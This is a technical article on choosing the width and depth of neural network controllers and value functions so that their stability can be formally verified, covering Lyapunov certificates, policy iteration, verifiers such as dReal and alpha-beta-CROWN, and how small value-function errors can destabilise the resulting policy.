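# Choosing the size of neural controllers that must be formally verified

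## What network size changes in a proof about a controller

A neural controller is a neural network that takes the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns the input for its motor. Engineers can train one when nobody can write the system's control law by hand. Testing covers only the states that somebody tried, whereas formal verification uses a computer program to prove that a property, such as stability or collision avoidance, holds for every state in a given set. An early target was a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) report that they verified safety properties of a prototype when the general technique had only recently begun to handle networks of ten or more units.

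A larger network can follow the ideal control law more closely, which makes the property to be proved more likely to be true. However, it also gives the verifier more cases to check.

### The controlled system and its cost

Many of the systems in this field have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The state x is a list of n numbers, and u is the control input. The function f(x) gives the state's rate of change when the input is zero, and the matrix g(x) gives the effect of the input on that rate. The target state is x = 0, and f(0) = 0, so the system stays there when the input is zero. A policy π is a function that maps the state to an input. Substituting u = π(x) into the equation gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)π(x), which depends only on the state.

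Comparing policies requires a cost. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard one, the integral of Q(x) + uᵀRu over all future time, where Q is positive everywhere except at the target and the positive definite matrix R weights control effort. The value function V(x) is the total future cost from x under a given policy or, as here, under the best one.

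The best policy follows from V in two lines. Over a short time the controller pays Q(x) + uᵀRu per second while V changes at the rate ∇V(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u), and under the best input the two must cancel:

min over u of [ Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇V(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ] = 0.

The bracket is a convex quadratic in u, so its minimum lies where the derivative 2Ru + g(x)ᵀ∇V(x) is zero, which gives

u = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇V(x).

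One example is the system dx/dt = x + u with cost x² + u². Without control, x grows exponentially from any nonzero start. Trying V(x) = px² in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives u = −px and reduces the equation to 1 + 2p − p² = 0. The positive solution is p = 1 + √2, so the best policy is roughly u = −2.41x.

A designer can therefore train a network either as the policy itself or as the value function V, and in the second case derive the policy from the formula. The formula uses only the slope of V, so a network with accurate values can still yield a poor policy if its slopes are inaccurate.

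### What a Lyapunov certificate guarantees

A proof of stability usually rests on a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that the closed loop can only lose. The function V must meet three conditions on the set of interest:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- ∇V(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) < 0 at every other state, so that V falls along every trajectory.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the third condition requires V to be smaller at the next state than at the present one. A value function is a natural candidate for V. By the equation above, V falls at the rate Q(x) + uᵀRu under the best policy. This rate is positive away from the target, so an exact and smooth value function meets the conditions, but a network that only approximates it may not.

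Verifiers usually check a box of states, but decrease throughout the box does not guarantee that a trajectory reaches the target, because it can leave the box while V is still falling, and the certificate does not cover the states outside. The usual remedy is to choose a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c, that lies inside the box. A trajectory that starts there cannot leave, because V would have to rise. The sublevel set is then part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop reaches the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, check that at each state in the box, either V(x) is above c or the decrease condition holds. (Where the sublevel set touches the edge of the box, the motion must also point inward.) They warn that requiring decrease on the whole box often fails even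 when a valid certificate exists.

The proof usually has a small gap near the target. The rate of decrease is zero at the target and so small close to it that numerical tolerances hide its sign. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes this as a severe bottleneck for interval-based solvers. It excludes a small ball around the target and covers it with a separate argument based on a quadratic function. Without that argument, the certificate guarantees only that trajectories reach the ball. Even the complete proof applies only to the equations, and Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the model an engineer designs with usually differs from the machine that runs.

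### Units, width and depth

The simplest network here has one hidden layer:

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘᵀx + bₘ).

Each term is a unit, m is the width, σ is the activation function, and training sets the numbers a, w and b. A ReLU unit uses relu(z) = max(0, z), which is flat and then rises in a straight line, while a tanh unit uses a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into another, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. Some authors also count the output layer and call the formula above a two-layer network, so depths from different papers may not be directly comparable.

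The choice of activation function affects how smooth the policy is. A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions and is affine on each one, so its slope is constant within a region and jumps at the borders. If such a network serves as V and g is constant, the policy derived from V jumps too. A tanh network has a smooth slope and gives a smooth policy, but the verifier then has to handle curved functions.

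The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes, but it does not give the number of units needed. It also does not show how to find the weights, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. George Cybenko proved the theorem in 1989 for S-shaped units, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) adds the later result that it holds for every continuous activation that is not a polynomial.

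Later results do give numbers, but designers can rarely use them directly. Mukherjee and Talukdar present a 1993 bound by Andrew Barron, under which some network with m + 1 units has a mean squared error of at most 4r²C²/m on a ball of radius r. Here C measures how strongly the function oscillates. By this bound, halving the typical error takes about four times as many units. Nobody knows C in advance for the value function of a real machine. The bound also limits only the average error in the function's values, while a stability proof must hold at every state and the policy depends on the function's slopes.

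For some functions, depth can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. A tent-shaped function takes a handful of ReLU units, and each further composition of the tent with itself doubles the number of peaks. A deep network can stack these compositions with a few more units for each one, while Mukherjee and Talukdar recount a proof that much shallower networks need exponentially many units to approximate the result. Whether a policy or a value function has a similar structure depends on the system.

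### Four kinds of verifier

All verifiers search the set for a state that breaks the property, and succeed if they can show that there is none. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking the Lyapunov conditions for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast on every instance, and the methods differ in what makes them slow.

**SMT solving.** An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. The user writes the violation of the certificate's conditions as a formula, and if the solver shows that no state satisfies it, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, which *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) feeds back into training. Formulas with sines are undecidable in general, so the solver dReal works up to a tolerance δ. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for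 Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) supplied the theory. The answer "unsatisfiable" is exact, but "δ-satisfiable" means only that some change of at most δ in the formula would give it a solution, so it may be a false alarm. The solver divides the set of states into boxes, bounds each expression by interval arithmetic, discards the boxes that cannot contain a solution and splits the others. Extra units loosen the intervals, so the solver needs more and smaller boxes. Solvers that treat ReLU units exactly have more work for a different reason, since each unit adds an either-or to the formula and the combinations multiply. Reluplex, the verifier that Kuper and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, postpones these splits and often avoids them.

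A mixed-integer program describes a ReLU network by linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable per unit for whether it is on or off. An optimiser then searches for the worst state, and its answer is exact up to numerical tolerance. With N units there are up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns. Optimisers rule out most of them in groups, but Everett describes the solution times as often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size. The method also handles only piecewise-linear functions, so tanh units and curved dynamics must be approximated first.

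**Bound propagation with branch and bound.** This method trades exactness on each box for speed. If the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between l < 0 and h > 0, the output is at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1, and at most h(z − l)/(h − l). Chaining these linear bounds backward through the network gives a linear bound on the whole expression and takes about as much computation as one gradient. If that bound determines the expression's sign, the verifier is finished with the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again on the halves, where the bounds are tighter. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this kind, processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, which grows when many units can be either on or off and when the state has many dimensions.

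In **step-by-step reachability**, the verifier starts from a set of initial states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state one time step later, and repeats. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe over that period. Unlike a Lyapunov certificate, the result covers only a finite horizon. Each set is a little too large, and because the network's output affects its next input, the excess compounds from step to step. Splitting the initial set limits the excess, but the verifier must then run every step once for each piece.

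### A proof by hand

The system dx/dt = x + u is small enough to verify on paper. Its policy here is π(x) = −2relu(x) + 2relu(−x), a network with one hidden layer of two units. The Lyapunov candidate is V(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x), which is |x| written as a network. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The only kink is at x = 0, so there are two linear regions.

For x > 0, relu(−x) is zero, so the policy gives u = −2x. The closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x and the slope of V is 1, so V changes at the rate 1 · (−x) = −x, which is negative.

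For x < 0, relu(x) is zero and the policy gives u = 2 · (−x) = −2x. The closed loop is again dx/dt = −x, which is now positive. The slope of V is −1, so V changes at the rate (−1) · (−x) = x, which is negative.

The only border between the regions is the target, so the proof is complete and holds for every starting state on the line. In general, borders could complicate the proof because V has no gradient there. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that if the closed loop is continuously differentiable, strict decrease of V inside every region is enough. Here the kinks of the two policy units cancel, since the policy is −2x. A typical ReLU policy leaves kinks in the closed loop, so their theorem as stated does not cover it.

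Removing one unit leaves π(x) = −2relu(x). For x < 0 the control input is zero, so the closed loop is dx/dt = x and V changes at the rate −x, which is positive. A trajectory that starts at −1 diverges to minus infinity. The property is therefore false and cannot be proved, even with more computing time.

The correct two-unit policy also shows how a verifier can fail to prove a true property. If x ranges over [−1, 1], plain intervals put each ReLU output in [0, 1], u in [−2, 2] and x + u in [−3, 3]. The true range of x + u = −x is [−1, 1]. The computed range is three times as wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two units never being on together or for u depending on x. With the two-line bounds and α = 0, the upper bound is x + 2(1 − x)/2 = 1 and the lower bound is x − 2(x + 1)/2 = −1, which match the true range.

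The difference grows over time. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the next state is approximately x + 0.1(x + u), so the true set shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, from [−1, 1] to about [−0.35, 0.35] after ten steps. Plain interval bounds instead widen by a factor of 1.3 per step, reaching about [−13.8, 13.8].

Even two-dimensional problems need a computer. Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate this with a candidate V that has eight ReLU units in one hidden layer and divides a square into sixteen linear regions. Positivity is easy to check because V is affine on each polygonal region, so its minimum there is at a corner. The decrease condition is harder to check because the dynamics are nonlinear even where V is affine, and each region needs its own branch and bound. This candidate violates at least one condition in ten of the sixteen regions, and the counterexamples are used in further training.

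### Too few units, or too many

A pendulum experiment by Meng and colleagues shows the risk of using a small network. They computed value functions using networks with one hidden layer of either 50 or 100 units, then derived policies from the formula above. The two sequences of value functions looked alike and seemed to settle after five rounds, but the policy from the 50-unit network did not stabilise the pendulum, while dReal verified the policy from the 100-unit network. The larger network also had twice as many training points, so width may not fully explain the difference.

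The number of units alone does not predict how long verification takes. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) reports dReal times of about 60 seconds for two hidden layers of 20 units, 200 seconds for two of 30, and 2,000 seconds for three of 10. The slowest network had the fewest units, but it was also the deepest and narrowest. Kuper and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in early experiments with their own solver, where many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than a few wide ones, though their tasks were also different.

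Any verifier works within some limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every problem had a time limit, and that a tool that ran out of time scored zero even if the property was true. For a controller's designer, too few units leave errors that make the property false, and too many leave a true property unproved when time runs out. A counterexample at least shows where the controller or its certificate fails, but an answer of "unknown" does not tell the designer whether to add or remove units.

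## Value functions with one hidden layer: width, accuracy and verification time

Meng and colleagues used a value function with one hidden layer of tanh units, varied its width, and recorded how accurate it was and how long dReal took to verify it. They also trained it in two ways, and the training method affected verification more than the width did.

In their approach the policy is not a separate network. It comes from the slope of V, which leaves one network to verify instead of two. Substituting the formula for the best input into the decrease condition gives

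∇Vᵀf − ½ ∇Vᵀ g R⁻¹ gᵀ ∇V < 0,

and V is the only learned function in it. A designer who trains a policy and a Lyapunov function separately has to put both networks into this condition, and the verifier must bound them together.

### Policy iteration

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is hard to solve because it contains the square of V's slope. Policy iteration replaces it with a sequence of easier equations. It starts from a policy π₀ that already stabilises the system and repeats two steps:

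1. Evaluate the policy πᵢ by solving Q(x) + πᵢ(x)ᵀRπᵢ(x) + ∇Vᵢ(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)πᵢ(x)) = 0 with Vᵢ(0) = 0. The solution Vᵢ is the total future cost of πᵢ from each state.
2. Improve the policy by setting πᵢ₊₁(x) = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇Vᵢ(x).

The equation in step 1 is a partial differential equation because it involves the slope of Vᵢ along every state variable. Since πᵢ is already known, the slope of Vᵢ never appears squared, so the equation is linear.

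For example, if the system dx/dt = x + u has cost x² + u² and the first policy is u = −2x, the closed loop is dx/dt = −x. Substituting V₀(x) = px² in step 1 gives x² + 4x² − 2px² = 0, so p = 2.5. Step 2 then gives the policy u = −2.5x. The next two evaluations give p ≈ 2.4167 and p ≈ 2.41422. The best possible value is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41421.

Meng and colleagues prove that if step 1 is exact, every policy in the sequence stabilises the system, the cost never rises from one round to the next, and Vᵢ converges to the value function of the best policy. Their proof also covers value functions with kinks. For example, the system dx/dt = xu with cost x² + u² has the value function 2|x|, which has no slope at the target. A second proof covers networks that only approximate Vᵢ, but it assumes that training can make the error as small as desired and gives no rate of convergence, so a designer cannot use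 it to choose the number of units.

### Two ways to train the network

The gradient of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units has a short closed form:

∇V(x) = a₁tanh′(w₁ᵀx + b₁)w₁ + … + aₘtanh′(wₘᵀx + bₘ)wₘ,

where tanh′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z). This is useful here because the evaluation equation, the policy and the decrease condition all depend on the gradient. In a deeper network, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and the later factors depend on the outputs of the earlier layers.

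**ELM-PI** is named after the extreme learning machine, a network with random hidden weights in which only the output weights are trained. The algorithm draws every w and b at random and keeps them fixed. It also draws a random set of states. At each state, the evaluation equation becomes one linear equation in the unknowns a₁, …, aₘ, because everything else in it is known. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the algorithm finds the output weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. Standard software solves this linear least-squares problem directly, with no risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. However, by the paper's estimate, the computation grows with the cube of the width when the number of sampled states grows in proportion to the width.

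**PINN-PI** uses a physics-informed neural network, which learns to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points. It adjusts all the weights, including those in the hidden layer, by gradient descent. This means the error is no longer a simple quadratic function of the weights, so gradient descent may stop far from the best solution. Meng and colleagues ran 10,000 gradient steps in each of ten rounds of policy iteration. They used a single hidden layer to make the comparison with ELM-PI fair, although PINN-PI can train networks with several.

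### How accuracy changed with width

To measure the error of V, the experiment needed a problem with a known solution. The test system has n state variables, each with its own control input:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ³ + uᵢ,

and the cost per second is the sum of xᵢ² + 2xᵢ⁴ + uᵢ² over all the variables. The best value function simplifies to the sum of xᵢ² + xᵢ⁴. Its slope in each variable is 2xᵢ + 4xᵢ³, so the best policy is uᵢ = −xᵢ − 2xᵢ³. The variables do not affect one another, but neither algorithm makes use of this fact.

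The table gives selected results on the box where every variable lies between −1 and 1. The error is the largest difference from the true value function at the test points.

| State variables | Units | ELM-PI error | ELM-PI training (s) | PINN-PI error | PINN-PI training (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.126 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 237 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.00088 | 0.18 | 0.0050 | 273 |
| 2 | 200 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 | 0.0099 | 336 |
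| 2 | 400 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 | 0.017 | 560 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.0077 | 2.6 | 0.012 | 762 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 285 | 0.026 | 1,034 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.033 | 347 | 0.035 | 1,122 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,052 | 0.044 | 3,305 |
| 5 | 6,400 | 0.064 | 53,479 | 0.091 | 5,907 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2.3 | 63,404 | 0.14 | 6,995 |

(ELM-PI ran on a conventional processor and PINN-PI on a graphics processor, so the training times are only roughly comparable. Wider networks also had more training points, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of width.)

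In two dimensions, ELM-PI is faster and far more accurate than PINN-PI, except at 50 units. Its advantage disappears as the dimension grows. ELM-PI needed 100 units to reach an error of about 0.001 in two dimensions, and between 400 and 800 in three. In four dimensions, its error was still 0.003 with 3,200 units. In six dimensions, the true value function rises from 0 to 12 across the box, so an error of 2.3 is almost a fifth of its range. PINN-PI's error is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 nearly everywhere in the table. With 800 units, its error was 0.06 even in twelve dimensions, after about 74 minutes of training.

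Barron's 1993 bound helps explain why random hidden weights scale so badly. Its rate of 1/m for the mean squared error holds for any number of state variables, provided that the hidden weights suit the target function and the constant C is finite. C is the integral of |ω||F(ω)| over all frequencies ω, where F is the Fourier transform of the target function, and it can grow quickly with the dimension. Barron also proved that if the hidden units are fixed in advance, as in ELM-PI, no choice of output weights can guarantee a mean squared error below the order of 1/m^(2/n) for every function with the same C. In six dimensions, halving the root-mean-square error could then take 64 times as many units instead of four times as many.

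Both results concern the worst function in a large class, and the test function is much easier than that. When the width rose from 50 to 200 in two dimensions, ELM-PI's error fell by a factor of about 150,000, while Barron's bound guarantees only a factor of two. PINN-PI trains its hidden weights, yet extra units hardly reduced its error. A lack of capacity cannot explain its error in two dimensions, because ELM-PI found a network of the same form and width with an error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent did not find one as accurate. Adding units is therefore a sensible response to a large ELM-PI error, but for PINN-PI it would be better to improve the training.

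Barron's bound does not cover the gradient of V. For the gradient, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) uses a 1990 theorem, which shows that one hidden layer of tanh units can match a smooth function and its gradient as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set. The theorem does not give the number of units needed.

### How long dReal took

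A single hidden layer also suits dReal's interval arithmetic. On a box of states, the input wᵀx + b of a hidden unit is an affine function in which each state variable appears once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. Since tanh is increasing, the range of the unit's output is exact too. The bounds become loose only when the solver adds up the units as if each could take its extreme value independently of the others, and when it multiplies the gradient by the dynamics. In a deeper network, these sums are the inputs to the next layer, so their bounds are already loose before the second nonlinearity is applied.

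Meng and colleagues used dReal to check three conditions for the test problem. V must fall at a rate of at least 0.0001 wherever it lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the set where V ≤ 1.99 must not touch the edge of the box, and the set where V ≤ 0.01 must lie within a distance of 0.1 from the target. Together, these conditions ensure that every trajectory from the larger set reaches the smaller one. The second condition allows little error, because the true value function equals 2 at the closest points on the edge of the box, such as (1, 0), and a network that is more than 0.01 too low there fails.

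The verification times, in seconds on a laptop with a limit of 1,800, were as follows.

| Units | PINN-PI, one variable | ELM-PI, one variable | PINN-PI, two variables | ELM-PI, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 6.99 | counterexample | timeout |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 0.68 | timeout |
| 200 | 0.14 | 4.13 | 1.88 | timeout |
| 400 | not reported | not reported | 6.10 | timeout |

For PINN-PI in two dimensions, each doubling of the width roughly tripled the time. The best choice in this sweep was 100 units, since 50 failed and anything above 100 took longer to verify without being more accurate. The largest error was a poor guide to the outcome. The 400-unit network had a larger error than the 50-unit one in the accuracy tests, but dReal verified it. (The paper warns that results vary somewhat with the random seed.)

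The ELM-PI timeouts are more surprising. The 400-unit value function is so accurate that it very probably meets all three conditions, so dReal most likely failed to prove a true statement. The 50-unit function has an error of 0.126 and may well violate a condition, but dReal found no counterexample.

Meng and colleagues say they have no robust explanation, but suggest that large output weights could be responsible. Randomly drawn hidden units often resemble one another on a small box. Least squares can then reproduce fine details by giving similar units large weights of opposite sign, so that their contributions almost cancel. The sum is accurate, but interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation.

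Suppose two units both compute tanh(x) and have output weights of 1,000 and −999. Their sum is tanh(x), which ranges from 0 to about 0.1 when x lies between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and gives a range of about −100 to 100, which is 2,000 times too wide. The excess shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, so the solver needs boxes about 2,000 times narrower to compensate. In two dimensions, that could mean four million times as many boxes.

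They suggest L2 regularisation as a remedy, which adds a penalty proportional to a₁² + … + aₘ² to the training error. Training is still a linear least-squares problem, so it stays fast, but the solution is less accurate. In two dimensions, ELM-PI can lose some accuracy and still be accurate enough, since dReal could verify a PINN-PI value function with an error of 0.005. They did not test this remedy. They also mention two other possible causes: dReal's implementation may have a peculiarity, and gradient descent may tend to find functions that are easier to verify.

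In pendulum experiments, dReal verified value functions from both ELM-PI and PINN-PI at 50, 100, 200 and 400 units, so the failed 50-unit policy described earlier was not typical of that width. ELM-PI trained in less than three seconds at each width, while PINN-PI took more than four minutes.

### More layers: LyZNet and its successors

The same research group also built LyZNet, a Python tool that trains neural Lyapunov functions by solving Zubov's equation and verifies them with dReal (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024). The equation's solution is 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so a good approximation can certify nearly the whole region. For a model of two connected electrical machines, a network with two hidden layers of 30 units certified 82% of the region, while a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree six certified 19%.

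An earlier paper from the group, *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023), directly compares architectures on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example with two state variables. The networks learned from the residual of Zubov's equation, from simulated trajectories, or from both, with only a small amount of simulated data. The last three columns give dReal's running times in seconds.

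| Hidden layers × width | Parameters | Residual only | Simulated data only | Residual and some data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 | 151 | 24 | 46 | 31 |
| 2 × 30 | 1,051 | 538 | 3,207 | 842 |
| 3 × 10 | 261 | 8,416 | 51,301 | 24,533 |

The network with three hidden layers has a quarter as many parameters as the one with two layers of 30 units, but with residual training it took about 16 times as long to verify. This longer time fits the explanation that interval bounds loosen from layer to layer. The certified share of the region of attraction rose only from 92% to 93%. Verification time also depended on the training method. With the same three-layer architecture, dReal took six times as long for weights trained on simulated data as for weights trained on the residual. The certified sets differed slightly in size, so the verification tasks were not exactly the same.

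Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, turned this experience into a rule of thumb for dReal: two hidden layers of up to 30 units, or three of up to 10. For a system with ten state variables, they went back to a single hidden layer to keep verification manageable. That network passed verification, but it certified a smaller region than a quadratic function did. Liu, Meng and Zhou (2024), in *LyZNet with Control*, stayed within the rule when they extended LyZNet to policy iteration. They used PINN-PI with two hidden layers of 20 units to improve a pendulum's initial policy, and dReal verified the result.

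A small network does not speed up verification much if the state has many dimensions. In the *LyZNet* paper, dReal ran for more than 12 hours on a quadratic Lyapunov function for a ten-variable system without returning an answer, even though no neural network was involved. After LyZNet split the system into five two-variable parts, verification took about two seconds. Not every system has a structure that allows such a split.

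More recent work from the group uses α,β-CROWN as well as dReal and has verified much wider networks. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, Liu (2026) trained value functions for a pendulum with one hidden layer and random hidden weights, as in ELM-PI. The verifier had to prove that the error in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is at most ε times Q(x) at every state in the set. Under the paper's assumptions, this implies that the network differs from the optimal value function by at most a fraction ε. With 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, the smallest provable ε was 0.0013, 0.0022, 0.00022 and 0.00014, and verification took 27, 28, 132 and 654 seconds, respectively. Going from 400 to 800 units made verification take about five times as long and reduced the error bound by only about a third.

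In these runs, α,β-CROWN verified networks with random hidden weights at widths where dReal timed out in 2024. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the verifier, because the system and the property were also different and α,β-CROWN ran on a powerful graphics processor.

The paper on anchored networks allows a closer comparison because Liu ran both verifiers on the same Lyapunov functions. Each function multiplies a simple function known to work near the target by a positive correction from a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. For the model of two electrical machines, dReal took 1,045 seconds on 48 parallel jobs and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a graphics processor. For a second system, whose behaviour near the target is cubic, dReal took 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53. dReal was therefore faster on the second system while α,β-CROWN was slower, although the correction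 networks were the same size. For the ten-variable system, Liu used three hidden layers of 256 units. Neither verifier produced a proof, and Liu could only test the conditions at random states. All of the roughly half a million sampled states inside the candidate set passed.

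## How errors in a value function reach the closed loop

In the pendulum experiment by Meng and colleagues, the 50-unit value function looked as good as the 100-unit one, but its policy did not stabilise the pendulum. The paper's details of that ELM-PI run are inconsistent. The text gives 100 training points, the figure's caption gives 200, and a table marks an ELM-PI controller with 50 units as verified. The random hidden weights differ from run to run, and the paper does not identify which run produced each result.

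The paper's plots of V against the pendulum's angle could not have revealed an unstable policy, because they don't show the slope of V with respect to the angular velocity ω. The policy depends only on that slope, since the motor's torque acts directly only on ω. With the paper's values for mass, length and control cost, the policy is u = −10 ∂V/∂ω. A slope error of 0.05 therefore changes the torque by 0.5, while gravity never exerts a torque of more than 0.49 on this pendulum.

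Width had a more consistent effect on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three state variables. In simulations, ELM-PI policies with 100 and 200 units were unstable, while those with 400 and 800 units stabilised the system. In order of width, the four policies took 0.7, 1.6, 7 and 47 seconds to train. The number of training points grew with the width here too.

### A small error in value and a large error in control

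With one state variable, the test problem from the previous section becomes dx/dt = x³ + u with cost x² + 2x⁴ + u². The optimal value function is V*(x) = x² + x⁴, and the optimal policy is u* = −x − 2x³. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −x − x³, so every trajectory converges to the target.

Suppose that training returns a slightly wavy function instead:

V̂(x) = x² + x⁴ + 0.01(cos 20x − 1).

V̂ is zero at the target and differs from V* by at most 0.02. Between −1 and 1, V* rises to 2, so the error is at most 1% of its range. However, the slope of the extra term is −0.2 sin 20x. The formula for the policy multiplies this by −½, so the closed loop becomes

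dx/dt = −x − x³ + 0.1 sin 20x.

Near the target, sin 20x is approximately 20x, so the last term is approximately 2x. The closed loop is then dx/dt ≈ +x, and the policy now pushes the state away from the target. Farther out, the sine term is too small to overcome −x, and the state moves inward. The state settles where 0.1 sin 20x = x + x³, about 0.094 on either side of the target.

At these resting points, the faulty policy accumulates a cost of about 0.009 per second indefinitely, so its total cost is infinite. The best policy has a total cost of 2 from x = 1, an amount the faulty policy accumulates in less than four minutes at rest.

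Making V̂ more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. If V̂ has an extra term a(cos kx − 1), the value error is at most 2a, the policy error is at most ak/2, and the closed loop near the target is dx/dt ≈ (−1 + ak²/2)x. Each derivative multiplies the error by k.

| | a = 0.01, k = 20 | a = 0.0001, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value error | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Largest policy error | 0.1 | 0.01 |
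| Closed loop near the target | dx/dt ≈ +x | dx/dt ≈ +x |
| Distance of the resting points | 0.094 | 0.0095 |

The value error in the second column is 100 times smaller, but the target repels the state just as strongly. The resting points are only ten times closer to it, matching the tenfold drop in policy error. In this example, if the policy error is at most δ, the state always comes to within δ of the target, because −x is larger in magnitude than the error at any greater distance.

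Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, prove a more general result. If the best closed loop converges exponentially and the largest policy error is small enough, trajectories that start near the target end within a distance proportional to that error. (*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses worst-case policy errors to derive sufficient network sizes.)

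Near the target, V̂ is close to −x², so it violates the positivity condition and a verifier would reject it. The certificate that Meng and colleagues used, which excludes a ball of radius 0.1, would also fail, because the set where V̂ ≤ 0.01 extends to about 0.17. With a ball of radius 0.2, all three of their conditions would hold, and the certificate would correctly guarantee that trajectories reach the ball, although they never converge to the target.

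The training error is a less reliable check. If policy iteration evaluates u* and obtains V̂, the error in the evaluation equation is 0.2 sin(20x)(x + x³). This error reaches 0.37 at the edge of the box but stays below 0.02 within 0.1 of the target. A loss that averages squared errors over the whole box therefore gives almost no weight to the region near the target, which determines stability.

### What a bound on the value error guarantees

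*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives a well-known reinforcement learning guarantee for policies derived from an approximate value function V̂. It applies to discrete-time systems with finitely many states and inputs. A discount factor γ below 1 weights a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. The greedy policy chooses the input that minimises the immediate cost plus γ times V̂ at the next state. If V̂ is within e of the best value function V* at every state, the greedy policy costs at most 2γe/(1 − γ) more than the best policy.

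The proof is short. For simplicity, suppose that each input leads to a single next state. (The theorem also covers random transitions.)

1. Let z be the state where the greedy policy loses most, and let L be that loss. At z, the best input leads to state y and the greedy input leads to state w.
2. According to V̂, the greedy input is at least as good as the best one. Replacing V̂ with V* changes each side of this comparison by at most γe. The immediate cost of the greedy input plus γV*(w) is therefore at most V*(z) + 2γe.
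3. From w onward, the greedy policy costs at most V*(w) + L, because no state has a greater loss than z. Its total cost from z is therefore at most V*(z) + 2γe + γL.
4. This gives L ≤ 2γe + γL, and so L ≤ 2γe/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the bound is 19.8, or 198 times the value error.

A two-state system shows when the loss can be this large. At state A, the controller can move to the target B at no cost or stay at a cost of s per step. Staying at B costs nothing, so V* is zero at both states. Suppose V̂ is −e at A and +e at B. The greedy policy compares γe for moving with s − γe for staying, so it stays at A whenever s is below 2γe. Its total cost is then s/(1 − γ), which approaches the bound of 2γe/(1 − γ) as s approaches 2γe. A loss this large requires errors of the full size e with opposite signs at the two possible next states, and a controller that repeats the same mistake forever.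 Errors in a trained network rarely follow this pattern, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the bound as probably loose.

The greedy policy in this example never reaches the target, yet its loss stays within the bound. Discounting keeps the total cost finite even if the state never reaches the target, so a finite loss does not imply stability. Singh and Yee themselves warn that with a small enough discount factor, never reaching a goal may have only a slightly higher cost than reaching it. As γ approaches 1, the bound goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for the undiscounted costs in the pendulum and scalar examples.

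The bound can sometimes show that a trajectory comes near the target at least once. If each step outside a region around the target costs at least c, a trajectory that never enters the region has a total discounted cost of at least c/(1 − γ). The greedy policy's trajectory from a starting state x must therefore enter the region if c exceeds (1 − γ)V*(x) + 2γe. With the numbers above and V*(x) = 2, this threshold is 0.218. The trajectory may later leave the region.

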